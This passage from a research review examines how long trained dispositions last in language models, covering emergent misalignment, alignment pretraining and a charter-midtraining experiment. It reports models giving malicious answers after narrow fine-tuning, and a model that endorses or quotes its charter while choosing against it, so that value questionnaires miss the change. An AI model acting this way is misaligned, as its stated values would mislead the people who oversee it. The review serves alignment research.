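Further training can also remove an unwanted disposition. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored such a model's alignment by fine-tuning it on a few hundred benign examples (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

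Elasticity does not readily explain this, because the model returned to its assistant character, which it had acquired after pretraining. The theory could be broadened to cover a return to whatever state preceded a model's most recent, smaller round of training. The benign examples might also have taught good behaviour directly.

The original character may survive the harmful training in suppressed form. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), steering single internal features returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment. Steering could also make aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. If so few features control the change, a few hundred training examples could plausibly reverse it.

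A model's answers can become less consistent even if their average stays the same. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeatedly asks models the same questions while they play the same persona. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced the stability of their answers by 75% on average, but secure code also reduced it by 60%. The changes after secure code were mostly a single point on the rating scale, while insecure code more often moved an answer by two points or more. None of these models had undergone character training. A tester who asks each question only once after fine-tuning could mistake this variation for a change of personality.

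### Alignment text before post-training

Some developers try to make a disposition last by introducing it before post-training, the instruction and preference training that turns a base model into an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face a tempting but harmful option and choose the aligned one.

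Each of the test's thousands of scenarios offers an aligned and a misaligned action. On questions whose scenarios matched the documents, the base model without the added text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with it. The drop was similar, from 40% to 6%, on questions from sources the documents did not cover.

Both models then went through the same post-training, which included two passes through 2.15 million conversations. With a prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% and 9%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, so the adjusted preservation ratio is about 0.69. This is approximate because Tice and colleagues tested the base models with a different prompt and trained each version only once. They also found that the added text did not prevent emergent misalignment.

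A tendency towards misalignment did not last as well. Adding the same proportion of documents about misaligned AI raised the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model was less misaligned than the one without added text. The initial effect was small, so there was little to preserve, but the result still shows that traits learned early don't always last.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with larger models. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. In the experiments, models learn to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the lowest price. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow the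 charter.

After instruction training, the model was fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments where following the charter and choosing the lowest price gave the same answer. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples (2%) favoured price over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. In a model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, the rate of choosing the lowest price also fell, from 92% to 46%.

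The charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a questionnaire about its values would not have detected the change. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

This is a severe test, but it doesn't quite test whether an established disposition lasts. The conflicting examples were part of the training that taught the model to assign crews, so the model never had a settled habit of following the charter in that task. The other examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 conflicting examples showed which motive to follow. A closer test of durability would finish the unambiguous training first and then add the conflicting examples.

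The documents also had a weak effect on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning data consistently favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing any dispatcher applying them.

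### Amount, variety and order

One explanation of durability is that a disposition lasts longer if the model learned it from more examples and more varied ones. Wen and Zhang explain the durability of pretrained facts this way, and elasticity would similarly make a disposition learned from more data last longer. Models also realign quickly after narrow fine-tuning, which fits this explanation because the harmful training used fewer and less varied examples than the training before it.

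Other results are evidence against the idea that the amount of training data determines how well a trait survives. Tice and colleagues added their aligned documents to some models only in the last 1% of base training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, these models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had seen such documents throughout. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 examples had more effect than 190 million tokens.

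Varying the training, particularly its form, may matter more than increasing the amount. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same stories did. Baines and colleagues likewise found that worked examples of charter rules were more effective than descriptions. Both results suggest that a model needs training on examples of a disposition in action, although neither group tested how long the resulting behaviour lasted.

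The other explanation is that earlier learning lasts longer because later learning builds on it. Safety training comes late and fades under harmless fine-tuning, and emergent misalignment comes later still and fades within a few hundred examples. But in both cases the disposition learned last also had the least data behind it, so these results don't show whether the order or the amount of data explains the fading. Tice and colleagues' results separate the two to some extent, because the effects of documents added late were almost as durable as those of documents added throughout. At least some of the misaligned documents added late had a lasting effect, unlike those added from the beginning.

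The content of the later training seems to predict a trait's durability better than either explanation does. Refusal declined more after training on general instructions than after training on maths, and 64 rehearsed answers largely protected it in Llama. Training on just 164 opposing examples reversed the charter preference. Glass and colleagues also proposed that the content of later training explains why their refusal edit faded more than their brevity edit.

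Character training would be a good way to isolate the effect of variety, but a search found no study that measures a trained character after later fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues have two versions of each persona, one trained only by distillation and one also trained on varied text the model wrote about itself. An experimenter could give the first version more distillation until both had the same amount of training, then fine-tune both on maths problems with LoRA. If the second version kept more of its persona, variety would be the likely reason. Training a third version on the second's material in the opposite order would test whether order matters.
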